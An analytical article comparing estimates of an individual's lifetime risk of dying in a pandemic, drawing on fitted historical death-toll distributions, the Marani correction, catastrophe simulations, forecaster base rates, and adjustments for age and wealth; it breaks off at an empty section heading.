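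Corral's log-normal described all 72 epidemics, while the power law worked only for the 43 that killed more than about 33,000 people. In a statistical test, the log-normal fit significantly better whenever the comparison included epidemics below about 360,000 deaths. For the 21 epidemics above that level, the log-normal's extra flexibility did not really improve the fit, so the test selected the simpler power law.

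That result seems to support Cirillo and Taleb, who care only about the tail. To check this, Corral generated artificial lists of 72 tolls from the log-normal and ran the same test on them. The test again selected a power law for the largest events, 23 of them on average, although all the numbers came from a log-normal. The artificial lists also matched the real one on the checks that Cirillo and Taleb had used, including the ratio of the largest toll to the sum. With a log-normal this wide, that ratio does approach zero as events are added, but 72 events are far too few to show it.

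The exponent of the fitted power law, 1/ξ, rises with the threshold, as it does for log-normal data. This is further evidence against a true power law, which should give about the same exponent wherever the fit begins. Corral's estimate was 0.34 for a threshold of 33,000 deaths, 0.45 for 360,000, and above 1, which would make the mean finite, for the highest thresholds.

Corral also objects that the estimator behind one of their graphs can only return positive shape parameters, so a positive result isn't evidence that the true shape is positive. This is correct for the graph but doesn't apply to the figure of 1.62, because a generalized Pareto fit can also return zero or a negative number. The figure still doesn't rule out the log-normal, since a sample of 25 from a log-normal this wide would probably give a positive shape as well.

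Corral concludes that a fat tail is plausible on theoretical grounds but that the historical list doesn't demonstrate it. In the simplest model of contagion, an outbreak stays small if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If the average is above one, the outbreak either dies out early by luck or keeps growing. If it is exactly one, outbreak sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 0.5, which is a shape of 2. Corral points out that people avoid contact as an epidemic grows, which pushes the average back towards one, so large epidemics may tend to end up near the value that produces a fat tail. However, real diseases and responses are more complicated than this model and could give a different exponent.

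A log-normal tail also implies a much higher expected toll than the historical average. Corral calculated the expected final toll of an epidemic that has already killed a million people. The 18 epidemics on the list that reached that size averaged 21 million deaths. The log-normal gave about 109 million, and a power law with an exponent below 1 gave infinity. Most of the artificial log-normal samples had averages near the observed 21 million, far below the log-normal's true average, which depends on rare samples with a gigantic toll. COVID-19 has since reached about 22 million by the World Health Organization's count of excess deaths, close to the simple average, but a single outcome can't show which average is right.

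### What the two fits do to the lifetime risk

The lifetime risk depends on the fraction of humanity each epidemic kills, not the death toll, and Corral also fitted both distributions to those fractions. Each fit gives an average fraction killed per epidemic, which replaces the recorded average in the earlier calculation. The table shows the results of applying Cirillo and Taleb's capping method to Corral's fits, with the fraction killed limited to 100 percent.

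| Method | Average fraction killed per epidemic | Lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded average | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Log-normal fit | 1.5% | about 3% |
| Power-law fit | 2.5% | about 5% |

The choice between the distributions matters less here than for raw tolls, where one of them has an infinite mean. By the list's central figures, the Black Death killed 35 percent of the world's people, so an unseen event could be at most about three times as large. For raw tolls, the limit of 7.7 billion deaths is 56 times the Black Death's toll. Corral warns that the form of the cap also affects the answer. Treating every value above 100 percent as exactly 100 percent would raise the averages to 1.7 and 2.8 percent.

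A fitted curve is less sensitive than a sum to errors in the death tolls of the two great plagues. Halving both tolls lowers the simple estimate from 2.3 to 1.4 percent but the power-law estimate only from about 5.1 to 4.9 percent, because the curve's slope depends on all 42 epidemics above its threshold and not mainly on the top two.

The weakness of this approach is that it relies heavily on moderate epidemics, which historians have recorded unevenly. Corral names ten Spanish epidemics between 1283 and 1800 that each killed more than 10,000 people but are missing from the list, and suspects that other countries have as many. Chroniclers were more likely to record a catastrophe than a moderate epidemic, so catastrophes are overrepresented and the fitted tail is probably too fat. Limiting the data to the 50 epidemics between 1485 and 2000 didn't remove the problem. The exponent was 0.33,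 about the same as before, which Corral attributes to the shorter list being incomplete to a similar degree.

The power-law figure of 5 percent is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. The log-normal figure is better supported because that distribution describes the whole list, but it is affected by the same gaps.

### Intensity since 1600

Marani and colleagues assembled a larger and more recent record of 476 epidemics since 1600 and used the 395 that began and ended by 1945. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and antibiotics ended many later epidemics, and they left out diseases that are still spreading, such as HIV. They merged overlapping outbreaks of the same disease, so plagues that struck different European countries in the same years count as one epidemic.

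They measured each epidemic by its intensity, in deaths per thousand people per year, instead of its total deaths. The 1918 influenza pandemic had an intensity of 5.7, based on a toll of 32 million. Deaths and duration were both known for 182 epidemics. Another 108 had killed fewer than 10,000 people. Only the dates were known for the remaining 105, which they assumed were small.

They fitted the generalized Pareto distribution to the 151 epidemics with an intensity above 0.001 per thousand per year, equal to about 8,000 deaths a year today, and estimated a shape parameter of 1.40. Changing the threshold between 0.0005 and 0.02 left the shape and scale nearly unchanged, a stability Corral did not find in the older list. Varying every intensity at random by up to 50 percent also made little difference. They did not report a comparison with a log-normal, so the result shows that a fat tail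 fits these data well but does not rule out other distributions.

The fitted curve gives the chance that an epidemic, once it has started, reaches a given intensity. For the intensity of the 1918 pandemic, that chance is about 0.35 percent. The chance per year also depends on how many epidemics start that year, which Marani and colleagues allowed to vary. If n epidemics start, the chance that none reaches a given intensity is the chance that a single epidemic stays below it, raised to the power n. In a year with 12 new epidemics, the most in their record, the chance that at least one reaches the 1918 intensity is 4 percent. They averaged these yearly chances over 20-year periods.

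Letting the rate of new epidemics vary over time is the main difference from the method of Cirillo and Taleb, who treat all of history as one sample. In the corrected results, the annual chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza ranged from 0.11 to 0.89 percent across the periods since 1600. Around 1918 it was about 0.55 percent, a recurrence time of 181 years. At the 2000–2019 rate of new epidemics, the recurrence time is 877 years, with a 95 percent range of 730 to 1,081. A conventional calculation with a constant rate gives 235 years.

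The range of 730 to 1,081 understates the uncertainty because it reflects only the random 50 percent errors in the recorded intensities. It doesn't include the possibility that the formula is wrong in the far tail or that the last 20 years are a poor guide to the next 70. By the formula, about 1.4 of the 395 epidemics should have been as intense as the 1918 pandemic, so the data contain almost no information about anything worse.

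### The COVID-19 estimate and its correction

Marani and colleagues estimated how often the world should expect a pandemic like COVID-19. By July 2021 countries had reported 3.5 million deaths in 72 weeks, which is about 2.5 million a year or 0.33 per thousand people. Research on Italy's epidemic suggested that, without restrictions, some countries would have had up to eight times as many deaths. Marani and colleagues applied that factor of eight to the whole world and got 2.63 deaths per thousand people per year. The 38 percent lifetime chance of such a pandemic that newspapers reported is based on this death rate.

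The figure was wrong because of a programming error. The journal published *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* in March 2023. According to the notice, as quoted in Likelier's *What are the odds of dying in the next pandemic?*, the code had counted the epidemics of two successive years as those of one. This inflated the number of epidemics per year and every probability that depended on it. The shape parameter of 1.40 did not change. Marani and colleagues added the revised code to their public dataset.

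The corrected figures replace all the recurrence times and lifetime chances from 2021:

| Estimate | 2021 (superseded) | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence time, intensity of 1918 | 400 years | 877 years |
| The same, if new diseases emerge three times as often | 127 years | 292 years |
| Recurrence time, COVID-19's recorded intensity | 59 years | 129 years |
| Recurrence time, eight times that intensity | 209 years | 523 years |
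| Chance of the eightfold event in 100 years | 38% | 17% |
| The same, if new diseases emerge three times as often | 76% | 44% |

The annual chance of an epidemic with COVID-19's recorded intensity is therefore about 0.8 percent, well below the 2 percent that news reports gave. The old lifetime figure is easy to find, partly because "about 38%" still appears in the summary box on the first page of the corrected paper.

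The event behind the corrected 17 percent is also hard to interpret. The intensity of 0.33 per thousand counts only confirmed deaths. Using the World Health Organization's estimate of 14.8 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 raises it to about 0.95. Under the same fit, an epidemic of that intensity recurs about every 260 years on average and has roughly a 32 percent chance of happening in a century. These figures better estimate how often something as deadly as COVID-19 should occur, because they are based on the pandemic that happened instead of a hypothetical one without any response.

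The scenario of tripled emergence also deserves some caution. Marani and colleagues base it on a recorded rise in new diseases between 1940 and 2000, and describe it as a change that could happen over decades. It would shorten the recurrence time for an epidemic like the one in 1918 to 292 years, which is still longer than the 181 years they estimate for the period around 1918. In their data the present looks unusually quiet, so the scenario is closer to a return to earlier conditions than to something unprecedented.

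### From intensity to the chance of being killed

Marani and colleagues could estimate recurrence times without setting a maximum toll because they worked with intensity, measured in deaths per year. Intensity has no fixed upper limit, since a very short epidemic could in principle kill at any rate. But a recurrence time doesn't give the chance of death. Calculating that chance requires the average toll, which, with a shape parameter of 1.40, is finite only if the calculation sets a maximum.

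For large caps, a shape parameter of 1.40 makes the expected toll grow in proportion to the cap raised to the power 1 − 1/1.40, or 0.286. Raising the cap tenfold therefore multiplies the expected toll by about 1.93.

Calculating lifetime risk from the fit also requires the current rate of new epidemics and their duration. The corrected chance of an epidemic like 1918 is 1 in 877 per year, and the chance that a single epidemic is that intense is 0.35 percent, which together imply about one new epidemic every three years. Duration matters because, at the same death rate, an epidemic that lasts three years kills three times as many people as one that lasts a year. The table gives the lifetime risk over 70 years for three caps and two durations.

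| Largest share of humanity that an epidemic can kill | If every epidemic lasts one year | If every epidemic lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.16% | 0.34% |
| 10% | 0.34% | 0.7% |
| 100% | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Choosing any cap in the table requires a judgment about how deadly a pandemic could be. A cap of 1 percent is too low, because the 1918 pandemic probably killed a larger share of the world's people. A cap of 100 percent assumes that the same curve continues to extinction, which would require a disease to infect nearly everybody and kill nearly all of them. Epidemics usually slow down as survivors become immune and people avoid one another. The Black Death may have killed between a tenth and a third of the world's people, so a sensible cap is probably above 10 percent and below 100.

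The choice matters so much because the expected deaths come from events outside the data. With a cap of 100 percent and one-year epidemics, epidemics that kill more than a tenth of humanity account for about two-thirds of the risk, although the fit implies that they occur almost 7,000 years apart on average. Their estimated frequency depends entirely on extrapolating the fitted curve from the epidemics of 1600 to 1945.

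The rate of new epidemics affects the estimates even more than the cap does. The record has about 1.1 new epidemics a year from 1600 to 1945, three and a half times the current rate. At that older rate, the figures in the 100 percent row would rise to 2.3 and 5.0 percent. Tripling the current rate would give 2.0 and 4.3 percent. The lower figures in the table therefore depend on epidemics continuing to start as rarely as they did between 2000 and 2019, a period that ended with the start of COVID-19.

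## Estimates from simulated pandemics and from forecasters

Pandemic risk can also be estimated by simulation instead of by fitting a curve to past epidemics. Insurers use simulation for earthquakes and hurricanes, where data are also scarce. Their catastrophe models build thousands of plausible disasters from their component parts and calculate the damage from each. Madhav and colleagues applied this method to pandemics. Their simulations give an average of 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics, which implies a lifetime risk of about 2.3 percent. Forecasters count recent pandemics and adjust the count by judgement, a cruder method that mostly gives lower figures.

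### How a pandemic catastrophe model works

The model's first input is how often a new virus starts to spread between people. For influenza, Madhav and colleagues used the gaps between pandemics over about five centuries, which average roughly 30 years. For viruses like the one that causes SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people in 2003, they assumed four outbreaks every 35 years. The annexes to *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response*, the 2025 Disease Control Priorities handbook that contains their chapter, list the other inputs.

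Each simulated outbreak begins with one infected person. The model picks the country at random, giving more weight to places where people are likely to catch a new virus from animals. It then draws the virus's traits, such as how many others each case infects and what share of infected people die, from ranges Madhav and colleagues took from earlier outbreaks. In nearly three-quarters of the influenza simulations, each early case infects between 1.7 and 2.1 others.

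The model divides the world into thousands of local populations and simulates the outbreak day by day. Infected people pass the virus to others nearby, commute to neighbouring districts and board flights in numbers based on airline data. Each of them later recovers or dies. Countries respond after a delay that depends on their preparedness score. For influenza the delay is 4 to 12 weeks, the response cuts transmission by only 3 to 10 percent, and vaccination starts after 180 days at the earliest. In some simulations no vaccine arrives. The outbreak ends when nobody is infected.

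Madhav and colleagues repeated this until they had 100,000 simulated years, each a possible version of next year. They then sorted the years from most deaths to fewest. The 1,000th worst year has 68 million deaths, so the chance of a year at least that bad is 1,000 in 100,000, or 1 percent. This chance is called the exceedance probability for 68 million deaths, and calculating it for every toll gives an exceedance curve. The average annual toll is the total deaths across all the years divided by 100,000.

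In nine out of ten simulated years, fewer than about 1,400 people die, but in one out of twenty, at least 5.6 million do. Few years have a toll between those because an outbreak usually either dies out early or spreads around the world. The table gives the annual chance that a respiratory pandemic of at least a given size begins, and the last column extends that chance to 73 years, the world's life expectancy.

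| Deaths, at least | In one year | In ten years | In 73 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6.3% | 48% | 99% |
| 10 million | 4.2% | 35% | 96% |
| 25 million | 2.6% | 23% | 85% |
| 100 million | 0.6% | 5.8% | 36% |

Madhav and colleagues put the annual chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at 2 to 3 percent, or one every 33 to 50 years. They compared the 6.5 million deaths that countries had reported by the end of 2022 with simulated tolls, which they reduced to allow for under-reporting. Comparing the World Health Organization's 22 million excess deaths with the full simulated tolls gives nearly the same chance, 2.9 percent. This is several times the chance implied by Marani and colleagues' corrected curve.

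### From the average toll to a lifetime risk

At the 2020 population of 7.8 billion, 2.5 million deaths a year is 3.2 deaths per 10,000 people. Over a 73-year life, that gives a risk of 1 − exp(−0.00032 × 73), which is 2.3 percent, or about one in 43. Over the 70-year life used with the historical record, the risk is 2.2 percent, compared with 2.3 percent from Cirillo and Taleb's whole list.

The chapter also breaks the average down by age, which allows a check on the lifetime risk. The annual rate falls from 5 deaths per 10,000 infants to 0.9 per 10,000 teenagers, then rises to 3 between the ages of 20 and 59, 6.9 between 60 and 79, and 15 from 80 onwards. Adding up these rates for somebody who lives to 73 gives a risk of 2.4 percent. Somebody who lives to 90 has a risk of about 4.3 percent, a third of which comes in the last ten years.

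Influenza accounts for 1.6 million of the simulated yearly deaths and coronaviruses for 890,000. The influenza toll implies a 1.4 percent risk over 70 years, the same as recorded influenza deaths since 1889 imply. The coronavirus toll is about five times what the record since 1900 would give, because COVID-19 is the only coronavirus pandemic known from that period. Coronaviruses may also have caused some older pandemics, since nobody has established which virus caused the pandemic of 1889. Even so, the simulated coronavirus toll depends much more on assumptions than the influenza toll does.

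The simulated toll from influenza also depends on a strong assumption about how deadly a new virus can be. In the annexes, the share of infected people who die follows a Pareto distribution with a shape parameter of 2.17 and a maximum of 29 percent. If this is the generalized Pareto distribution, half of the simulated viruses kill less than about 0.2 percent of the people they infect, but the average share killed is about 1.5 percent. Halving the maximum would lower the average to about 1 percent. The simulation therefore has the same weakness as the fitted curves, because the expected toll depends on a cap that somebody has to choose.

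The simulated tolls still rise much more slowly with rarity than they would under a power law. A year with a 1-in-200 chance has 110 million deaths, and one with a 1-in-1,000 chance has 220 million, twice as many. Under a power law with the shape parameter of 1.40 that Marani and colleagues estimated, an event five times as rare would be more than nine times as severe. Simulated events with over 200 million deaths average 330 million, or about 4 percent of humanity, and account for 18 percent of the expected deaths.

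None of the simulated groups of events resembles the Black Death, and Madhav and colleagues left out bacterial diseases because treatments exist. The historical estimate of 2.3 percent comes mostly from two outbreaks of plague, while the simulated estimate comes from viruses that kill between 0.1 and 4 percent of the world's population. The two estimates are nearly equal, but they measure the risk from different events, so neither is good evidence for the other.

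Madhav and colleagues ran a separate simulation for Ebola and similar viruses. It gave 26,000 deaths a year, which is equivalent to a lifetime risk of about 1 in 4,000 for the average person, although 72 percent of the deaths would occur in Africa.

### The earlier estimate for influenza alone

Fan and colleagues' 720,000 expected influenza deaths a year amount to slightly less than one per 10,000 people at the 2015 population. Over 73 years, that gives a lifetime risk of 0.7 percent, about a third of the newer figure.

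They chose a formula for the exceedance curve and set its parameters from historical pandemics and insurance-industry modelling, without running simulations of their own. Six moderate influenza pandemics since the 1700s each killed between 0.03 and 0.08 percent of the world's people. In their estimate, moderate pandemics contribute only 0.05 deaths per 10,000 people a year, while severe pandemics contribute 0.93, or 95 percent of the total. A pandemic that killed 1.1 percent of humanity once every 118 years would produce the severe rate.

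The 1.1 percent corresponds to 20 million deaths in 1918. Fan and colleagues thought the true toll was probably far higher, since India, with 18 percent of the world's people, had lost 14 million, but they used a low figure out of caution. National estimates for 1918 support a toll of 30 to 45 million, which by the same method would give 1.4 to 2.2 influenza deaths per 10,000 people a year, compared with 2.0 in the simulation. A different toll for 1918 alone can therefore explain why the influenza estimate doubled.

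The higher influenza rate accounts for about half of the gap between 0.7 and 2.3 percent. Coronaviruses, which Fan and colleagues did not include, account for the rest.

In *Global health 2050*, the third report of *The Lancet*'s commission on health investment, Jamison, Summers and colleagues (2024) estimate a more than one in five chance that a pandemic will kill at least 25 million people within ten years. They estimate that COVID-19 had killed about 26 million by May 2023. They put the expected toll of pandemics at 2.5 million deaths a year, about the same as HIV, tuberculosis and malaria combined.

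Their "one in five" is the 23 percent in the table above. Madhav and colleagues wrote their study partly as a background paper for the commission, so the report adds no second estimate. Dean Jamison, an economist who led the commission, also co-wrote the simulation study and the earlier influenza estimate.

### Objections to the simulation

The most detailed criticism is *When models and reality clash* (2024) by REPPARE, a University of Leeds project that reviews the evidence behind pandemic policy. REPPARE prepared it for New Zealand's official inquiry into COVID-19. It addresses an earlier version of the chapter, a 2023 working paper by Madhav and colleagues.

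REPPARE finds it anomalous that the model gives a repeat of the 1918 pandemic a chance below 1 percent per decade but still produces an average of 2.5 million deaths a year. Part of the explanation is that the chance for 1918 comes from a flawed comparison. Madhav and colleagues compared historians' estimates of all deaths in 1918 with simulated tolls that they had reduced to allow for under-reporting, which makes 1918 look rarer than it is in the model. In the full simulated tolls, a pandemic as deadly as one that killed 30 to 45 million people in 1918, equivalent to 130 to 190 million today, has a 0.15 to 0.4 percent chance each year. The average is also high because the largest pandemics, though rare, kill so many people. Pandemics with more than 100 million deaths have a 0.6 percent chance each year and average around 190 million deaths, so they add 1.1 million deaths to the yearly average.

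REPPARE also objects that most of the expected deaths come from pandemics larger than any in modern records. The events with over 200 million deaths are that large, but the 1918 pandemic, scaled to today's population, falls in the next-largest group. Leaving out everything larger than the record would also make the average too low, because a short record of fat-tailed events usually misses the rare, very large ones.

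The objection about medicine is stronger, because antibiotics can now treat the bacterial pneumonia that followed influenza in 1918. The sources for the influenza death rates in the model include household surveys from 1918–1919 and a study of twentieth-century pandemics in Singapore, so part of the assumed deadliness comes from a time without antibiotics. REPPARE points to the ages of the simulated victims as a symptom. About 44 percent of the deaths are among people under 40, whereas COVID-19 killed mainly the old. (REPPARE goes too far in placing the highest death rate at ages 20 to 39. That group has the most deaths because it has the most people, and its rate is a fifth of the rate among people over 80.)

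REPPARE also argues that COVID-19 doesn't belong in a model of natural outbreaks, because it may have come from a laboratory. Its origin matters for preventing the next pandemic but matters less for a person's total risk, since removing COVID-19 from the natural category would mean adding a category for accidents.

Madhav and colleagues consider the estimate a lower bound because it covers only the acute phase and leaves out viruses unknown to science, slow pandemics like HIV, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. They also tested their assumption that the risk stays constant. The chance of a pandemic with at least 25 million deaths in the next 25 years was 48 percent under that assumption, 40 percent if the risk fell by 2 percent a year, and 72 percent if it rose by 5 percent a year.

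They do not give a margin of error for the 2.5 million. They could measure how much the average changes between sets of simulated years, but that margin is small, and reporting it would have suggested more precision than the model has. The important uncertainty is in the inputs, and outsiders can't vary them because Ginkgo Bioworks, the biotechnology company that employed most of the team, owns the code.

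### Forecasts that start from a base rate

Forecasters can also estimate pandemic risk without a simulation, by looking at how often similar pandemics have happened and then considering what has changed. In *What Comes After COVID*, an article in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cambeiro sets out each step of such a forecast. Cambeiro estimates the chance that a new pathogen will start a pandemic between 2023 and 2032 that spreads worldwide and causes more than 20 million excess deaths within three years.

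Cambeiro counted from 1900, because earlier records are sparse and medicine was very different. The list has 12 pandemics and smaller outbreaks of new diseases, and two of them, the 1918 influenza and COVID-19, passed 20 million deaths. HIV killed more than that but took longer than three years. Two events in 123 years is 1.6 percent a year, and multiplying by ten gives 16 percent for the decade. (Compounding the annual chance gives 15 percent.)

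The adjustments come next, each one a judgement without a formula:

| Reason | Forecast for the decade |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 16% |
| Better sanitation, hygiene and general health | 13% |
| Faster detection, vaccines and treatments | 10% |
| Better medical care | 8.5% |
| Masks and distancing | 7.5% |
| Accidental leaks from laboratories | 12% |
| Easier access to tools for engineering pathogens | 16% |
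| More contact between people and animals | 18% |
| Air travel | 19% |

The final 19 percent is close to the starting 16 percent only because the two sets of adjustments nearly cancel. More than half of the increase from 7.5 percent comes from laboratory leaks and engineered pathogens, which the simulation excludes. Without those two, applying the other upward adjustments in the same proportions gives about 9 percent for a natural pandemic. The simulation gives about 26 percent for a toll of 20 million. The two sources therefore differ by a factor of almost three on natural pandemics, even though their headline numbers are similar, at 19 percent here and "more than one in five" in *Global health 2050*.

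Cambeiro's starting base rate is uncertain because it rests on only two events. Cambeiro set the threshold at 20 million deaths to cover pandemics at least as bad as COVID-19, using *The Economist*'s estimate that COVID-19 had caused 20.3 million excess deaths by the end of 2022. A threshold of 21 million would leave one event and halve the base rate. Even with the threshold fixed at 20 million, the standard 95 percent limits for a count of two run from about 2 to 44 percent per decade.

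A forecast like this gives the probability of a large pandemic but not its death toll. The two pandemics Cambeiro counted killed about 2 percent and 0.3 percent of the world's people, or a little over 1 percent on average. Simulated years with at least 22 million deaths average 76 million, also about 1 percent. At that severity, a 19 percent chance per decade implies a lifetime risk of about 1.5 percent, and a 9 percent chance implies about 0.7 percent. Pandemics below the threshold would add a few tenths of a percentage point.

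Cambeiro also estimated that the next pandemic has a 47 percent chance of being caused by influenza, 21 percent by a coronavirus, 23 percent by a virus from another known family, and 9 percent by anything else. If these estimates are about right, the simulation of influenza and coronaviruses leaves out nearly a third of possible pandemics, which supports the claim that its estimate is a lower bound.

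In October 2024 the forecasting group Samotsvety used a lower threshold, estimating the chance that a natural pandemic will directly kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years. Six members gave estimates between 10 and 30 percent, and the group's combined estimate was 22 percent. They started from a base rate of 33.5 percent per decade, based on four such pandemics in the previous hundred years (the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968, HIV and COVID-19).

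They then lowered the figure because treatments have improved and the world has learnt something from COVID-19. They also weighed reasons for a higher figure, including public resistance to restrictions, antibiotic resistance and the H5N1 strain of bird influenza. Their base rate depends on the starting year, because the 1918 pandemic falls just outside the hundred years they counted. Counting from 1918 gives five events in 107 years, or a 38 percent chance per decade. Leaving out HIV, which the simulation does not cover, lowers the original base rate to 26 percent.

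The simulation gives a 48 percent chance of a pandemic that kills at least a million people. Samotsvety asked about deaths within a single year, but most respiratory pandemics of that size would count under either question. At this threshold too, the simulated risk is around twice the forecasters' estimate.

For larger death tolls the pattern reverses. *Four New Horsemen* reports an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, in which the median participant gave a 5 percent chance that a natural pandemic would kill more than a billion people before 2100. That is about one such pandemic every 1,800 years, whereas the simulated toll for a 1-in-1,000 year is only 220 million. If the survey's median were right, pandemics that kill more than a billion people would alone add at least half a percentage point to the lifetime risk. An informal survey is weak evidence,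 but it shows how much of the risk the simulation might miss if it underestimates the chance of the largest pandemics.

### Shared evidence and missing tests

None of these estimates is independent of the historical record or of the others. The simulation uses the historical timing of influenza pandemics, bases part of their deadliness on 1918, and uses COVID-19 to set the speed of vaccination and other inputs for coronaviruses. Fan and colleagues get nearly all of their expected deaths from a pandemic like the one in 1918. Cambeiro's base rate consists of 1918 and COVID-19. Samotsvety's forecast overlaps least with the others because its four events exclude 1918, but they include COVID-19, and the forecast gives no information about pandemics much larger than a million deaths.

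The agreement between the simulation and the average since 1900, both around 2 percent, is weaker evidence than it seems because both rely on the 1918 pandemic. If that pandemic was unusually severe for its kind, every estimate that relies on it is too high. The disagreements are more informative because they come from what each method adds to the shared record. The simulation includes a steady supply of coronaviruses with pandemic potential, and Cambeiro accounts for progress in medicine.

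The historical record allows a rough check on the simulated frequencies. Since 1889, three respiratory pandemics, which began in 1889, 1918 and 2019, have each killed a share of humanity equal to at least 10 million people today. The simulation's rate of 4.2 percent a year implies between five and six over the same 135 years. If that rate were correct, three or fewer would happen by chance about 18 percent of the time, so the record doesn't rule out the model, although it fits a somewhat lower rate better. A rising risk, which Madhav and colleagues consider likely, could also explain the gap.

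They tested the model against only the 2009 influenza pandemic and COVID-19, because the world was too different during earlier pandemics. For 2009, the simulated week of peak infection was close to the real one in most countries, but several simulated death tolls fell outside the published ranges, particularly in poorer countries. They found reasonable agreement for COVID-19, but they had also used data from that pandemic to build the model. Neither comparison tests the simulated pandemics with more than 50 million deaths, which account for two-thirds of the expected toll.

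Nobody has tested the simulation or the forecasts against a large pandemic that began after their publication. Forecasters can build a record on questions that resolve every few months, but skill at those may not carry over to events that happen a few times a century. Even the next 30 years passing without a pandemic that kills 25 million people would be weak evidence about the true rate. The chance of that is 45 percent if the annual chance of such a pandemic is 2.6 percent, as in the simulation, and 74 percent if it is 1 percent. Thirty such years would therefore raise the odds of the lower rate relative to the higher one by a factor of only about 1.6.

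## How one person's risk today differs from the historical average

The estimates so far are for an average person. Pandemic deaths have never been evenly distributed, so one person's risk can be several times higher or lower than the average, depending on where they live, how old they are and how much money they have. Their risk also depends on whether death rates from centuries without antibiotics or vaccines still apply.

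### Place and wealth

The best evidence about life in a badly hit city comes from London, where parish clerks recorded burials through a century of plague. Cummins, Kelly and Ó Gráda (2016), in *Living standards and plague in London, 1560–1665*, gathered about 930,000 burial records from 118 of the city's 130 parishes. In 1563, 1603, 1625 and 1665, burials were 5.5 to 6 times their normal level. Since about 3 to 3.5 percent of Londoners died in a normal year, they conclude that a fifth of the population died each time, within a few months. Excluding people who would have died anyway, plague killed 14 to 18 percent, or roughly one Londoner in six.

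London's burial registers rarely give a cause of death, and the city's official lists, which do, missed many plague deaths. Cummins and colleagues therefore also counted crisis deaths, meaning unusual rises in burials from any cause. They compared each week's burials with the same weeks in the three previous years and counted only the deaths above a high threshold. Between 1560 and 1665, crisis deaths made up 18 percent of all deaths in London, so someone who lived and died there in those years had nearly a one in five chance of dying in a crisis, usually plague. That lifetime risk is about eight times the 2.3 percent that Cirillo and Taleb's whole list gives for humanity.

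The 18 percent would have been higher if Londoners had lived longer. Over 106 years, the four great plagues and the two smaller ones of 1593 and 1636 killed the equivalent of about 78 percent of the city's population, or 0.7 percent a year. At that rate, a person who would otherwise live to 70 would have a 40 percent chance of dying of plague.

By the London plague of 1665, wealth had begun to protect people. In the plague of 1563, burials had risen more in the central parishes than in the rest of London. A century later the rich had clustered inside the old city walls, and burials in the richest parishes there rose about half as much as burials just outside the walls. Cummins and colleagues suggest that brick houses, better hygiene and distance from the poor may explain the difference. According to an article from CEPR, a network of economists, deaths rose first in the poorest parishes in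 early summer and reached the whole city by late summer, which would have given richer households a warning. Some of the gap may be due to people leaving, because the registers don't show what happened to families that fled to the country.

Death rates differed even more between whole regions in the 1918 influenza pandemic. *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality* (Murray, Lopez and colleagues, 2006) calculated excess deaths where good registers existed. According to CIDRAP News' *Study: 1918-like pandemic now would kill 62 million* (2006), they ranged from 0.25 percent of the population in Wisconsin to 7.8 percent in India's Central Provinces and Berar. Income explained about half of the variation between places, and 10 percent more income went with a death rate 9 to 10 percent lower. At that rate, doubling a region's income would roughly halve its risk. Murray and colleagues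 think income mattered through nutrition, other illnesses, living conditions and nursing care. Antibiotics can't explain the advantage of richer places, because nobody had them in 1918.

### Age

Murray and colleagues also confirmed that most of the people killed by influenza in 1918 were young adults, not old people. Many older people probably had some immunity from a similar virus that circulated in their childhood. In a modern repeat, people under 45 would account for 86 percent of deaths, according to NEJM Clinician. They made up about three-quarters of the world's population at the time of the study, so their risk would be about twice that of older people.

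In the World Health Organization's European region, people aged 60 or over made up 90 percent of reported COVID-19 deaths up to November 2021, according to *Estimated number of deaths directly averted in people 60 years and older*. But even among people over 60, the reported death rate between December 2020 and November 2021 ranged from 5.4 to 1,008 per 100,000 across 33 of the region's countries. Some of that range probably comes from differences in how countries record deaths, but COVID-19 was clearly much deadlier for this age group in some countries than in others.

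An individual's risk therefore depends on what kind of pandemic comes next. The following example adjusts a 2 percent average lifetime risk for somebody aged 25 and somebody aged 70. Over a 70-year life, 2 percent corresponds to an annual death rate of 0.029 percent. The example makes these assumptions:

- Half of the expected deaths come from pandemics like 1918, in which people under 60 die at twice the rate of people over 60. (Murray and colleagues' figures give this ratio for a dividing line at 45, so using it at 60 is a simplification.)
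- The other half come from pandemics like COVID-19, in which people over 60 account for 80 percent of deaths. Europe's 90 percent would be too high for the world, which has a younger population.
- People over 60 make up 14 percent of the world's population.
- The 25-year-old lives to 80 and the 70-year-old to 85. Both live in a country of average risk, and the annual rate stays constant.

In a pandemic like 1918, these assumptions give people under 60 a death rate 1.08 times the average and people over 60 a rate 0.54 times the average. In one like COVID-19, the multipliers are 0.23 and 5.7. Averaging the two kinds of pandemic gives 0.65 for people under 60 and 3.1 for people over 60. The 25-year-old therefore has a risk of about 0.7 percent in the 35 years before turning 60 and 1.8 percent in the 20 years after, for a total of 2.4 percent after the usual conversion.

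| Person and period | No age adjustment | All pandemics like 1918 | Half of each kind | All pandemics like COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 25, rest of life | 1.6% | 1.4% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Aged 25, next ten years | 0.29% | 0.31% | 0.19% | 0.07% |
| Aged 70, rest of life | 0.43% | 0.23% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Aged 70, next ten years | 0.29% | 0.16% | 0.9% | 1.6% |

With an equal mix of the two kinds of pandemic, a 25-year-old has a higher risk than a 70-year-old over the rest of their life, but the 70-year-old has almost five times the risk over the next ten years. The 25-year-old's risk is above the 2 percent average because somebody who lives to 80 spends a quarter of their life over 60, while only 14 percent of the world's people are that old. The death rates by age in Madhav and colleagues' simulation give almost the same risks for the rest of life, 2.4 percent at 25 and 1.4 percent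 at 70.

Adjusting for wealth is harder. Murray and colleagues' projection of a modern repeat of the 1918 pandemic implies a death rate of about 0.1 percent in the United States and 2.5 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. But COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, or about 0.3 percent of the population, roughly the same share as worldwide. Rich countries have older populations, and a disease that kills mainly old people can cancel the advantage of good hospitals and nutrition. Lowering the risk estimate for people in rich countries is therefore much better justified for pandemics like 1918 than for pandemics in general.

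### Medicine and the old death rates

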